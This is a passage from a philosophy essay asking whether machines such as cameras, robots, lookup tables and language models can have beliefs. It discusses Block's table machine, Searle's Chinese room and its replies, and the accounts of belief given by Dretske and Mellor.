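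Everything so far is compatible with many views about machine belief. Functionalists can accept it because the camera's signal has hardly any of the effects of a belief. Behaviourists can too, because a camera doesn't answer questions, change its mind or choose the ripest tomato, and it can't pass a Turing test. Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief* describes views on which an entity made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted and reacted outwardly as a person with that belief would. Even these views give no reason to credit the camera with beliefs, because it doesn't behave like a believer.

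The argument also doesn't count against the view that the philosopher John Searle named "strong AI" in *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980). On this view, a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other cognitive states, but nobody supposes that a camera's circuit runs the right program. The argument doesn't count against the definition, evidence and usefulness claims either, because they are about machines that do something the camera can't.

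### From a camera to a robot

The obvious way to strengthen the argument is to give the camera a spoken output. Suppose an engineer connects it to a circuit that plays a recorded voice saying "red" whenever R−Y is above 0.42 and B−Y is below zero. The tomato's values in the table trigger the recording. A bright orange colour, with R = 1, G = 0.5 and B = 0, does not, because its R−Y is about 0.41, just below the threshold.

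This device is more than a transducer, because it gives the same output for many different shades of red. Dretske thought that recognising a colour or a letter requires discarding information in this way. The output is also correct, at least in bright white light. But the device seems no closer to having a belief. The speaker may have made the recording years before anyone grew this tomato. If a technician swaps in a recording that says "green", the circuit works just as before, and nothing else in the device conflicts with the new word. So producing the right output from the information is not enough for belief either.

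Someone could object that this sets the standard too high, since we allow simple animals something like beliefs. Smith and Jones (1986), in *The Philosophy of Mind*, discuss a frog that catches flies. They concede that it may be misleading to say without qualification that the frog *believes* there is a fly in front of it, and suggest that the frog "takes it that" there is one. Their theory of perception needs only a minimal, belief-like state that registers information. Could the device with the recording have such a state?

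Whether the device has a "belief-like" state depends on what the thin notion of belief requires. A frog that registers a fly can catch it, and whether it tries presumably depends on whether it is hungry. The device outputs "red" whenever the voltages cross the threshold, and it does nothing else. If a belief-like state must have some connection with what a creature needs and does, the device has no such state. If the state only has to register information, the device has one, but so does a set of kitchen scales, and the notion is too thin to help decide whether a machine has beliefs.

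Suppose the camera is now in the head of a robot that converses as well as the best chatbots and can find its way around a kitchen. When Ava asks for something ripe to put in a salad, the robot looks along the shelf and brings her the tomato. It says that strawberries are the same colour but would taste odd. She then switches on a red lamp and holds up a sheet of paper, and the camera produces the signal for pure red. The robot says the paper is probably white, since everything else in the room has turned red too.

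People also correct for unusual lighting. Smith and Jones give the example of a red bus that looks khaki under sodium street lamps. On their account, someone who sees it acquires a propensity to believe that the bus is khaki, and would believe it if nothing interfered. But someone familiar with these lamps has other beliefs that block the propensity, and judges that the bus is red. Something similar seems to happen in the robot. The camera gives the same signal whether or not the robot has registered the change of lamp, so the signal alone can't explain why the robot says that the paper is white.

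Many people who were certain about the camera will be less certain about the robot, partly because their reasons no longer apply. They could say that the camera's signal had no further effects, and that the device with the recording would say "red" whatever else was going on. They can't say either of these things about the robot. Repeating the argument with the robot in place of the camera requires the premise that the robot doesn't believe the tomato is red, which is what the two sides disagree about.

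This makes the intuition too weak to serve as a premise, but it doesn't show that the robot has beliefs. Fluent speech makes people credit machines with understanding, as it did with ELIZA, and some of the hesitation about the robot may have the same cause.

The camera's lack of beliefs does not show that the robot has none. A critic might argue that it does, because recording only added a circuit to the camera, the robot only adds more circuits, and no single addition could turn a non-believer into a believer. But an embryo has no beliefs either, and it becomes an adult through small changes, none of which seems to turn a non-believer into a believer, so the same reasoning would imply that adults have no beliefs. Belief may come in degrees, or it may start at a point that nobody can identify, and in either case small steps can lead from something without beliefs to something with them.

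### The circuit and the machine that contains it

The camera's lack of beliefs doesn't entail that the robot has none. The camera in the robot's head is the same one that stood in the studio, and installing it there didn't change its circuit, but that circuit is only part of the robot.

Mellor gives the counterexample in his essay. When he sees a rainbow, light strikes his retinas, and signals pass through several stages before he believes that there is a rainbow. He argues that neither the retinas nor the optic nerves believe anything, mainly because they have no desires for beliefs to combine with. On his view, a belief is a state of the whole person, as acceleration can be a change in the motion of a whole car. The carburettor opening and the wheels turning faster make the car accelerate, but neither event is the car's acceleration.

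Mellor allowed that some believers have parts that also have beliefs, such as churches, firms and unions, which get their beliefs from those of their members. But he thought that this can't go on for ever, and that it stops with people, who don't get their beliefs from parts that have beliefs. If he is right, at least one kind of believer has no believing parts, so we can't conclude that a thing has no beliefs just because none of its parts do.

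Some properties do belong to a whole only if they belong to at least one of its parts. If no part of a wall contains gold, for example, then the wall contains no gold. To show that belief is such a property, the critic would have to explain how people come to have beliefs. A dualist can try by saying that a person has an immaterial part as well as a body, and that the immaterial part does the believing. Smith and Jones find overwhelming difficulties in dualism, including the question of how an immaterial mind could affect a body. Another critic might say that living neurons can together produce beliefs, although no single neuron has any, but that electronic circuits can't. That may be so, but it is a claim about what brains and circuits are made of, and the camera example doesn't support it.

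Defenders of machine understanding make a similar point about Searle's Chinese room. They argue that even if the person following the rules doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system might. This is a good reply to anyone who argues only from the part to the whole, but it leaves open whether the whole understands or believes anything. For example, neither a filing cabinet nor any of its drawers has beliefs.

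It is more useful to ask what happens to the signal after it leaves the robot's camera. In his 1978 chapter, Dretske distinguishes a system's responses from those of its components. A detector can respond correctly even though the system that contains it has detected nothing. For example, the metal strip in a thermostat may bend with the temperature but sit too far from the electrical contacts to affect the furnace. If someone unplugs the cable behind the robot's camera, the camera's signal will still carry the information that the tomato is red, but that information will no longer be available to the robot. In a 2006 answer on AskPhilosophers, Louise Antony sets a similar condition for knowledge, that the information has to be information *for* the machine.

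At its simplest, Smith and Jones's theory of perception says that to perceive is to acquire beliefs through receptors that provide a reliable "information-transmitting interface between the believer and the world". A camera can serve as such an interface, and the theory suggests that this would be its role in the robot. In the studio, the camera supplied information to nothing that anyone took for a believer, except perhaps the engineer. In the robot, it may supply information to a believer, but examining the camera more closely won't show whether it does.

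### Believing nothing and experiencing no colour

People may also be so sure about the camera because they think nothing looks red to it. This is a claim about experience, and it could be true of a machine that had many beliefs about colour.

Our reluctance to say that the camera has beliefs doesn't seem to rest on its lack of colour experience, though using colour as the example makes it easy to confuse the lack of belief with the lack of experience. A set of kitchen scales carries the information that the tomato weighs 120 grams, and we are just as reluctant to say that the scales believe this. Hardly anyone would explain that reluctance by saying that the scales don't know what it is like to feel a weight.

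The vision scientist Stephen Palmer used a similar machine to argue about experience. *Overlooking the resources of functionalism?* (Jakab, 1999) sets out two versions of Palmer's argument. In one, a colour machine in a room does everything that functionalism requires for telling colours apart and for behaviour that depends on colour. A functionalist should then conclude that the machine has colour experiences. According to the argument, this conclusion is implausible, so functionalism is probably wrong.

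The other version puts the reader in the machine's place, which avoids the objection that we can't know what it is like to be the machine. You learn the machine's computation and carry it out yourself, so you meet all the same requirements. If functionalism is right, doing the calculation should be enough to give you experiences of colour. It plainly wouldn't, just as calculating R−Y wouldn't make the page look red.

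Jakab does not dispute the claim that neither you nor the machine would have the experiences, but denies that functionalism implies that you would. The colour machine is at most a model of one subsystem of the brain. Jakab asks whether the visual part of a brain, separated from the rest and floating in a suitable solution, would have colour experiences if given the right stimuli. It helps to produce them in a whole brain, but it is questionable whether it would do so alone. A functionalist can say the same of the machine.

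This seems right. A whole brain's experience doesn't show that an isolated part would have experience too, just as a part's lack of experience doesn't show that the whole lacks it. Palmer could answer by enlarging the machine until it modelled an entire brain. But then it would be more like the robot than the camera, and it would be less obvious that it experienced nothing.

Jakab's reply to the other version is more speculative. Perhaps to experience red is to *undergo* a certain type of state, such as a pattern of activity in V4, a brain area that processes colour. Someone who works through the computation with pencil and paper mostly uses other parts of the brain, so the pattern needn't occur in V4, and there is no reason to expect an experience. Jakab admits that the account is very sketchy. He suggests that it might be possible to identify the relevant state by the computation it performs,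 which would make the account functionalist. But the person in the room performs the colour computation too, so Jakab still has to explain why it matters where or how the computation happens. If his explanation appealed only to the biology of V4, the account would no longer be functionalist.

Even if Palmer's argument succeeded and the machine experienced no colour, it could still have beliefs about colour, unless belief requires experience. Smith and Jones describe a case from Edward Craig in which you are out in the country on a dark night. Everything looks black, but you are strongly inclined to believe that there is a green light in a particular direction. The inclination turns out to be reliable, and tests show that it depends on your eyes being open and facing the right way. If you gave in to it, you would believe that there was a green light although nothing looked green to you.

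They also give an example of experience without belief. A scientist tells a volunteer that an electrode in her brain will make her seem to see flashes of light, but that there won't be any real ones. During one trial, the scientist secretly uses a real flash instead. The volunteer sees it, but because of what the scientist told her, she doesn't believe there was a flash.

Real patients are harder to classify. Another commentary on Palmer, printed beside Jakab's, describes HJA, a man who had advised on colour before a brain injury left him seeing only shades of grey. When researchers gave him patches that differed in hue but not in brightness, he could still match them better than chance. But his confidence was unrelated to his accuracy. He often felt sure of wrong matches and thought he was guessing when he was right.

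HJA's brain clearly still processed some information about colour, but it is doubtful that he believed the patches matched when he thought he was guessing. In that respect he was more like the camera with the recording than like the person convinced there is a green light in the dark. His case shows that someone can lose the experience of colour and keep some ability to respond to it, but it isn't a clear case of belief without experience.

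Smith and Jones accept that a person can acquire particular beliefs through the senses without any experience. They doubt that anyone could acquire *all* the beliefs that go with ordinary human sight this way, because some of them are about one's own state of mind, such as the belief that the light looks green. In Craig's example you would lack that belief because you would think everything looked dark. A robot could therefore believe that the tomato is red without believing that it looks red. If the robot also believed that the tomato looked red to it, Smith and Jones would find it very difficult to imagine that the robot experienced nothing.

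## Machines imagined to pass the test without believing anything

To refute the definition claim, a critic needs a machine that believes nothing but, unlike the television camera, passes the behavioural tests. Philosophers have had to imagine such machines, because the two sides would disagree about whether a real machine that passed had beliefs. The two best-known examples are the lookup-table machine and the Chinese room.

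### Block's lookup-table machine

Block starts with a test of fixed length, such as an hour. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible typed conversations is finite, though huge. A team of programmers goes through them and keeps every conversation in which the second speaker's remarks are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, the programmers imagine a definite person giving them, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha. They record the whole collection on tape. The machine then works as follows:

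1. The judge types a remark, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second remark, B.
3. The judge types another remark, C.
4. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one at random and prints its fourth remark, and so on until the hour is up.

If the judge asks whether yellow tomatoes would do for a sauce, the machine prints a good answer because somebody wrote down that exact exchange in advance. Block also describes a more economical version, structured as a tree. The programmers store one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each thing the judge might type next, and the machine follows the branches.

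Either version has a sensible reply to anything the judge could type. Yet Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. This view allows for thinkers that work differently from humans. Block imagines Martians who behave like us but whose psychology follows quite different principles, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny them intelligence. The table fails because its processing is so elementary. Block can't say exactly what richer processing would involve, but he doesn't think he has to, just as we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive even if we had no better one.

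Block's argument is about intelligence, but in a note he also says that the machine has no mental states, which would rule out beliefs. This seems right if a belief is a state with a certain functional role. Nadia's belief that ripe tomatoes are red affects what she says about sauces, stains and traffic lights, and if she came to think that ripe tomatoes were blue, many of her answers would change together. The machine does keep track of the conversation, because its place in the tree depends on every remark so far. But its replies about sauces and stains are separate entries. A technician could change "red" to "blue" in one of them without changing the others, and the machine has no single state that influences them all as Nadia's belief influences her answers.

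Giving the machine a body wouldn't necessarily rule out a lookup table. Block supposes that Martians have eyes like film cameras, which send the brain pictures made of black and white dots. There are finitely many such pictures, and so finitely many sequences of them in a given time. Programmers could in principle store a movement for every sequence. The kitchen robot that fetches a tomato and isn't fooled by a red lamp might therefore be using such a table, and watching it for longer wouldn't reveal this unless the table ran out of entries.

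### The size of the table

Suppose that the judge and the machine use a vocabulary of 10,000 words and that every remark is 20 words long. Each of the 20 places can hold any of the 10,000 words, so the number of possible remarks is

10,000²⁰ = (10⁴)²⁰ = 10⁸⁰.

Most of these are nonsense, such as "spoon" repeated twenty times. Still, there are 10⁸⁰ of them for a single turn, which is roughly the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. For ten remarks, there are (10⁸⁰)¹⁰ = 10⁸⁰⁰ possible sequences.

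The tree is smaller because it holds only one reply to each remark. If the judge makes five of the ten remarks, the tree has (10⁸⁰)⁵ = 10⁴⁰⁰ complete paths. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives the same figure for a table with one response to each possible 100-word conversation. The programmers can't make the tree much smaller by leaving out nonsense, because the judge may type it and a sensible person would respond to it.

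No real storage device could hold all the possible conversations, even if the judge always made sense. Block takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them are meaningful. An hour's test might contain 100 sentences, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. The computer scientist McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows longer remarks and arrives at a tree with about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ positions. The problem is worse for a robot, because a single glance at a grid of only 100 by 100 black or white dots could show any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ pictures, or about 10³⁰¹⁰.

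### Can the definition claim survive the table?

One objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block answers that it only needs to be logically possible, and he is right if the claim is that passing the test defines thinking. But Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, argue that Turing offered no definition and claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that did well in his game would think. A machine that nobody could build is not a counterexample to that claim.

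A table this large can't exist, so no machine that passes the test will be one, and passing can still count as evidence of belief. The systems that have passed can't be tables of whole conversations. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models Jones and Bergen tested, contains about 405 billion adjustable numbers, or roughly 4 × 10¹¹, far too few to hold an entry for each of 10⁸⁰ remarks.

A real machine might still use a mixture of stored replies and tricks. Block suggests that a few trees, combined with devices like ELIZA's, might do as well in the test as most people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation. McDermott doubts that anyone could use tricks to shrink the table enough without doing serious AI research. For example, a judge might type, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that." A pure table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given, while a program that copies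 the name into a labelled slot needs only one. But that program is no longer a pure table, and it has a single state that affects many later replies, as a belief would.

McDermott added in 2013 that no program had come close to passing. Language models have since passed, so it now matters how they do it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) contrasts the retrieval in Block's machine with flexible and efficient processing of what the judge types. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates the difference with multiplication. A table that stops at 12 × 12 can't supply the answer to 13 × 12, but a method of multiplying can. A model that handles new questions must have something like a method, though it is often hard to tell whether a question was new to it.

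Another reply is that the thoughts the machine expresses are other people's. Block agrees that any intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. He compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. McDermott, following the philosopher Richard Purtill, concludes that the machine shouldn't count as having passed the test. If an actor secretly typed the replies during the test, that would be cheating. It would still be cheating if a crowd of actors recorded a reply to every possible next remark and the machine played back the right one. The actors could work two remarks ahead, then three, until they had recorded replies for every conversation the test could contain before it began. McDermott sees no point at which this stops being a disguised conversation with the actors.

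This reply protects a revised version of the definition claim, which counts only answers that a machine produces for itself. But the revision makes the origin of the behaviour matter, which is a large concession to Block. He also points out that the same tape could arise by cosmic accident, without any programmers, and he thinks the machine would be just as unintelligent. The reply is more useful to the evidence claim, since a recording, like a letter, is normally evidence that somebody had beliefs, but these may not be the beliefs that the recording expresses. For example, a programmer who writes "I adore tomatoes" for Aunt Bertha need only believe that she would say so.

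### The table as an optimised mind

McDermott notes that almost everyone who hears Block's argument accepts it. His objection is more radical than the other two, because he suggests that the table might have whatever mental states an ordinary program could have. He first assumes that a program could accurately model Aunt Bertha's mind. The program reads a remark, works out a reply from a store of what Bertha believes, updates the store and waits for the next remark.

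Compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run, often speed code up by working out results in advance. With unlimited space, a compiler could treat the Bertha program like this:

1. Replace the instruction to read a remark and react to it with a separate branch for every remark the judge could type.
2. In each branch, where the remark is now fixed, work out the reply and the updated store of beliefs in advance.
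3. Do the same for every possible next remark, and keep going until the hour has no room for more.
4. Throw away the stores of beliefs, which nothing consults any longer.

The resulting program is equivalent to the lookup table. If the original program stored the fact that Bertha's husband is called Herb, the new one contains it only as the reply "Herb" in a vast number of branches. None of the changes affects what the program prints. McDermott asks at what point the program stopped being intelligent, and finds no plausible answer. If he is right, we can't be sure that the table lacks beliefs, so it doesn't refute the definition claim. He doesn't offer this as a defence of the Turing test, though, and thinks the test has mostly been bad for AI research.

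The argument's weakness is that the compiler only has to preserve the program's output. Suppose a program works out 7 × 8 by adding up eight sevens, and a compiler replaces the sum with the number 56. The program still prints the same answer, but it no longer does any addition. Someone who thinks that belief depends on inner processing can say that Bertha's beliefs disappeared in the same way. The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't show that the beliefs are still there, because they may have disappeared gradually.

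It is also hard to see how the compiler could work out Bertha's replies without doing the same computation the model would have done. If that computation is enough for belief when the model carries it out, it should be enough when the compiler does. In that case the beliefs occurred while the compiler was building the table, and the table is a recording of them. McDermott calls the transformations mindless, but it isn't clear that this is right if they include all the reasoning of a mind.

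He is more convincing when he says that a tree diagram doesn't show how a machine gets from one position to the next. A computer that really thought, and ran for exactly an hour, would also have a finite tree of possible conversations. So a finite tree doesn't prove that a machine is mindless. To show that, we would have to know that the machine moves through the tree by mere retrieval, which is a fact about its processing.

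### Searle's Chinese room

Block objected to one very simple kind of processing, but Searle argued in *Minds, Brains and Programs* that no program is enough, however sophisticated. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could use stored information about restaurants to answer that he didn't.

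Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He also has rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and passing other symbols back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches "a script", "a story" and "questions". They call the rules "a program" and the symbols he returns "answers". Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still has no idea what the story is about.

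Searle has many beliefs in the room, including beliefs about which squiggle goes with which. But he doesn't believe that the customer left the hamburger uneaten, even though he has just handed out a sentence that means this. Searle allows the rules to be any formal program, not just the lookup table that *Representation in large language models* describes, so they could include rules for drawing inferences, storing facts and revising them. Requiring richer processing is therefore a good response to Block's machine, but it doesn't answer Searle.

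He later put the general argument in a form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic: their rules respond to the form of symbols and not to their meaning.
2. Human minds have contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.
4. So programs by themselves are not enough for minds.

The room is meant to support the third premise. If Searle can carry out every step of the program without learning what any symbol means, the steps don't seem to supply the meaning. Stevan Harnad makes a similar point, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by imagining someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese.

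Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine, but he denies that running the right program is enough to make one think. On his view, thought depends on what brains can cause, as photosynthesis depends on chemistry, and simulating thought no more produces it than simulating a rainstorm makes anyone wet. The comparison works if believing is like raining, but believing may be more like playing chess. Many people would say that a computer that works out legal moves and checkmates its opponent has played chess, not just simulated it.

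### The systems reply

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one component of the room, like the processor in a computer. The rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols are components too, and the whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't.

In *Minds, Brains and Programs*, Searle answers by imagining that he memorises the rules and the symbols, does all the calculations in his head and works outdoors. The whole system is then inside him. He still understands no Chinese, so he argues that the system doesn't either.

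This answer assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no system inside that person understands it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Copeland disagrees. He points out that modules in our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve them ourselves. The philosopher David Cole considers an unrestricted conversation in Chinese. If someone asked "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers wouldn't describe Searle's height or breakfast, and his memories and opinions wouldn't influence them. If the answers expressed anyone's beliefs, those beliefs would belong to a second mind in Searle's head, which is why this is known as the virtual mind reply.

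Searle had already rejected a version of this idea. He says the supposed Chinese-speaking subsystem knows only that one meaningless shape follows another, and nothing else about hamburgers. He adds that if an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, because we can describe digestion as information processing.

Searle's stomach example is a fair warning against attributing minds too freely. But a stomach can't answer questions about hamburgers, and functionalists require much more than running a program. The states between input and output must have the causes and effects that beliefs about hamburgers have. Searle would reply that even these states would be symbols without meaning, but that is the point in dispute, and his story of the man who memorises the rules doesn't establish it. The systems reply doesn't establish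 that anything in the room understands Chinese, either. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) argues that Searle's opponents still have to explain how the whole system could understand when the part that handles the symbols doesn't.

### The robot reply

Other critics agree that the room understands nothing, but they attribute this to its isolation from the world. They propose putting the computer inside a robot that sees through a television camera and acts with arms and legs. Such a robot could connect its symbols to hamburgers or tomatoes, much as a child does.

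Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Suppose the camera points at the tomato and its readings for red, green and blue (0.8, 0.2 and 0.1) reach him as Chinese numerals on a strip of paper. He consults his rules and passes out more symbols, which make a motor move the robot's arm towards the tomato. He doesn't know that the numerals came from a camera or that he has moved an arm. The camera has only given him more symbols to work with, so Searle concludes that the robot has "no intentional states at all". *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends the argument on the same grounds, that the camera supplies symbols and the motors turn symbols into movement.

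In *Minds, Brains and Programs*, Searle also says, rightly, that the robot reply gives up the view he was attacking, because it adds causal relations with the world to the program. But his opponents can give up that view and still hold that a machine with both the right program and the right connections to the world could believe that a tomato is red.

Searle's answer is less convincing against this more modest position, because it shows only that the man in the robot has no belief about the tomato. The robot might still have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests asking both of them what they see. The robot might name an old friend, while Searle, reached by telephone, would say he sees the same four walls. And if the robot went on a rampage, we wouldn't hold Searle responsible for the damage.

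The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted in 1980 that a program alone isn't enough for beliefs, but thought that a computer with the right causal connections to the world might have them. Connections that run through a little man in the robot's head may be the wrong kind, but that doesn't show that every kind would fail. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right connections were. A camera cable isn't enough; if it were, the camera in the studio would have given the recorded voice beliefs. Until someone explains what else is needed, the robot reply is only a promising start on a theory of belief.

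Searle concedes that if a robot behaved just like a person across a wide range of situations, it would be rational, even irresistible, to credit it with intentional states, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He would change his mind if he learned that it ran on a formal program. In effect, he accepts the evidence claim for machines whose workings we don't know. We know from the start that language models run on programs, so he would give their success in conversation no weight. Whether that is reasonable depends on his premise about syntax and semantics.

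### What is still in dispute

Bourget and Chalmers put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *what philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), the survey found 67% against and 18% in favour of the view that the Chinese room understands Chinese. Philosophers who deny that the room understands don't necessarily accept Searle's general conclusion, since defenders of the robot reply deny it too. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the field as deeply divided over whether language models understand what they read and write.

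Some of the disagreement is about how far to trust our intuitions about the room. LLaMa-3.1-405B does roughly one multiplication for each of its 405 billion numbers to produce one word or part of a word. A person who did one a second without stopping would need nearly 13,000 years. We can easily picture someone doing the arithmetic with a pencil, but it is hard to know what the whole process would amount to. Paul and Patricia Churchland compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. Daniel Dennett thinks speed is essential to intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees, and he seems right about belief, since a creature that took a year to form a belief would still have formed one. But slowness can make our intuitions about a system unreliable even if it makes no difference to whether the system has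 beliefs.

Critics also deny that a running program is only syntax. In a parody described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Chalmers argues that recipes are purely syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. The mistake in this argument is confusing the written recipe with the baking. Likewise, a program does nothing until a computer runs it, and the running computer is a physical system with causes and effects. Searle can reply that flour and eggs make a cake crumbly, but the causes in a computer have nothing to do with what its symbols mean. The parody doesn't answer that reply, but it shows that calling a program "formal" isn't enough to settle whether a computer running it has beliefs.

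### Three kinds of lack

The camera has a signal about the tomato but makes almost no use of it. The lookup table uses everything the judge types, but only to find the next entry. The room's processing can be as rich as anyone likes, but Searle says the room still lacks meaning. Someone can therefore deny that one of the three has beliefs and accept that another does. The table below gives the verdicts that fit most naturally with three views.

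| View | Camera | Lookup table | Room with a rich enough program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism that counts only conversation | No beliefs | Beliefs | Beliefs |
| Functionalism | No beliefs | No beliefs | Possibly beliefs, in the whole system |
| Searle's view | No beliefs | No beliefs | No beliefs of its own |

McDermott and Block don't fit neatly into a row. McDermott is a functionalist about belief but thinks the lookup table might have beliefs. Block has doubts about functionalism, but he rejects Searle's general conclusion and keeps his own verdict on the lookup table. He thinks that some systems in which a person manipulates symbols would be intelligent, and that others wouldn't be, because the causal relations among their states don't mirror those among ours.

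An engineer could trace the wires and find that nothing uses the camera's signal, or read the code and find that a machine only retrieves stored replies. But she couldn't find out that a robot's symbols mean nothing just by inspecting its wires and code. She would first need a theory of what gives any state its meaning, including the states of a brain.

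## What has to be added to a signal to make a belief

Brains pass signals along, as television cameras do. If Nadia can believe that a tomato is red and a camera can't, the difference must lie in what happens to her signals, how she came to have them, or what they are for. A theory of that difference has to exclude the camera without excluding creatures that plainly have beliefs, and it has to explain how a belief can be false.

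### Discarding detail

Dretske compared a picture of an apple with the statement that it is an apple. Both represent the thing as an apple, but the picture also shows its size, its colour and whatever lies beside it. He thought that seeing is like having the picture, and believing is like making the statement. When someone sees a red apple next to an orange and comes to believe that it is an apple, that belief doesn't represent it as red or as lying next to an orange. The visual experience also carries this information, and the person may form other beliefs from it.

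Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, makes the contrast exact by giving "digital" and "analog" special meanings. A signal carries the information that s is F in *digital* form if it carries no other information about s except what follows from s's being F. If it carries anything more specific about s, it carries the information that s is F in *analog* form. The remark "the cup has coffee in it" conveys that fact in digital form, while a photograph of the cup conveys it in analog form because it also shows roughly how much coffee there is.

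Suppose a car's speedometer registers 100 equally likely speeds, from 0 to 99 mph. Learning the actual speed provides log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information. Dretske imagines connecting the speedometer to a converter that plays one of four tones to tell a novice driver which gear to use. A tone that covers n speeds carries log₂(100/n) bits.

| Tone | Speeds (mph) | Number of speeds | Information carried |
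|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0–14 | 15 | 2.7 bits |
| Second | 15–24 | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| Third | 25–49 | 25 | 2 bits |
| Highest | 50–99 | 50 | 1 bit |

The speedometer gives different readings for 43 mph and 32 mph, but the third tone sounds at both speeds. Dretske held that a system doesn't recognise or classify anything unless it loses information in this way. A television camera doesn't meet this condition, because it passes on whatever its sensors register. He wrote that a computer that could do no more than this would be "merely a sophisticated transducer".

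The converter in the car meets the condition, and so does the circuit that plays a recorded "red" when two voltages are in the right range, but nobody thinks either of them believes anything. Dretske agreed that the converter lacks something essential, the ability to learn. The speedometer registers every speed between 30 and 35 mph, but the converter can't learn to give each of them its own tone. By contrast, a child who can't yet pick out daffodils may have better eyesight than her teacher, so the information she needs is already reaching her, and in time she learns to extract it.

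### Learning and misrepresentation

Dretske also uses learning to explain false beliefs. By his definition, nothing can carry the information that a thing is red unless that thing is red. Beliefs can be false, so believing that a thing is red can't just be carrying the information that it is red.

He uses a map to explain error. A patch of blue ink means that there is water in a certain place, even if a careless mapmaker has put it where there is only sand. It has this meaning because mapmakers use blue ink to carry information about water. The misplaced patch doesn't carry that information, but it belongs to a type that has that role.

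Dretske thought that learning could give patterns in the brain their roles, even though nobody assigns them. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects her until some structure in her head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If the same structure later responds to an aeroplane and she says "bird", she has represented the aeroplane as a bird, and her belief is false.

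This would also explain why she learns the concept of water and not the concept of oxygen. All water contains oxygen atoms, so every sample her teacher uses also carries information about oxygen. Dretske answers that she hasn't become sensitive to oxygen, and that we can check this by showing her rust, which contains oxygen but doesn't prompt her to say "water".

A fairly simple machine could meet all these conditions. Suppose engineers train the software in a camera on thousands of pictures, correcting it until it draws a box around every face, regardless of whose face it is, how large it is or how the light falls. The software's inner states acquired their role through training, and if it draws a box around an electrical socket, it has represented the socket as a face. Few people would say the camera *believes* the socket is a face. Either the camera does believe this, or a belief needs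 something more than a learned role.

The explanation of error also has a problem. Dretske tests whether the child has the concept of water by what she responds to after her lessons. If we apply the same test to her concept of a bird, her response to the aeroplane suggests that she learned something more like *bird or aeroplane* than *bird*, in which case her response was correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Dretske could reply that there were no aeroplanes in the lessons, so during them her response did carry the information that a thing was a bird. But an aeroplane would have produced the same response if one had flown over, and it is hard to see why that possibility should count only after the lessons end.

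Chater (1989), in *Information and Information Processing*, a doctoral thesis largely about Dretske's theory, treats misrepresentation as one of the theory's important difficulties. Chater also argues that the information any signal carries depends on which possibilities we count, and we can count them differently. Suppose that the car can travel only at 10, 20, 30 or 60 mph. Each of these speeds has its own tone, so the tones carry exactly as much information as the speedometer, and the converter discards nothing. Whether the converter classifies speeds or merely passes information on therefore depends on how we count the possibilities.

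Chater concludes that we can move the boundary between perception and cognition almost wherever we like. This is a serious objection, since whether a creature has beliefs shouldn't depend on which possibilities we find it convenient to ignore. A defender of Dretske could say that only the possibilities in the creature's actual surroundings count. That would help more with a frog in its own pond than with a machine that its owners might install anywhere.

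### Combining with desires

Dretske said that beliefs affect behaviour in association with desires, purposes and fears, and admitted that his account was incomplete. Mellor makes this association central to his own account, in which what a belief makes someone do always depends on what that person wants. In his example, he opens a tap because he wants water and believes that water flows only through open taps. The belief wouldn't make him do anything without the desire, nor would the desire without some belief about how to get water.

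Mellor uses this to show that his optic nerves have no beliefs, although he has. He refuses to rely on easier arguments. That a nerve isn't conscious proves nothing, because people have unconscious beliefs, and its inability to talk proves nothing either, because he supposes that some animals have beliefs without language. His argument is this:

1. A state is a belief only if it combines with desires to cause action.
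2. A nerve's response to light doesn't have to combine with anything to produce the nerve's output. The supposed belief *is* the output.
3. So the response isn't a belief.

Mellor argues that calling the response a belief would either add nothing or imply that the output has a kind of cause it doesn't have. By contrast, when Mellor himself sees a rainbow, he infers that it is raining and that he will get wet if he goes out. Whether he then stays in depends on whether he minds getting wet.

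The same argument excludes the television camera, whose voltages have the same effects whatever anyone wants. It also excludes a camera that detects faces, if detecting a face only makes a box appear around it.

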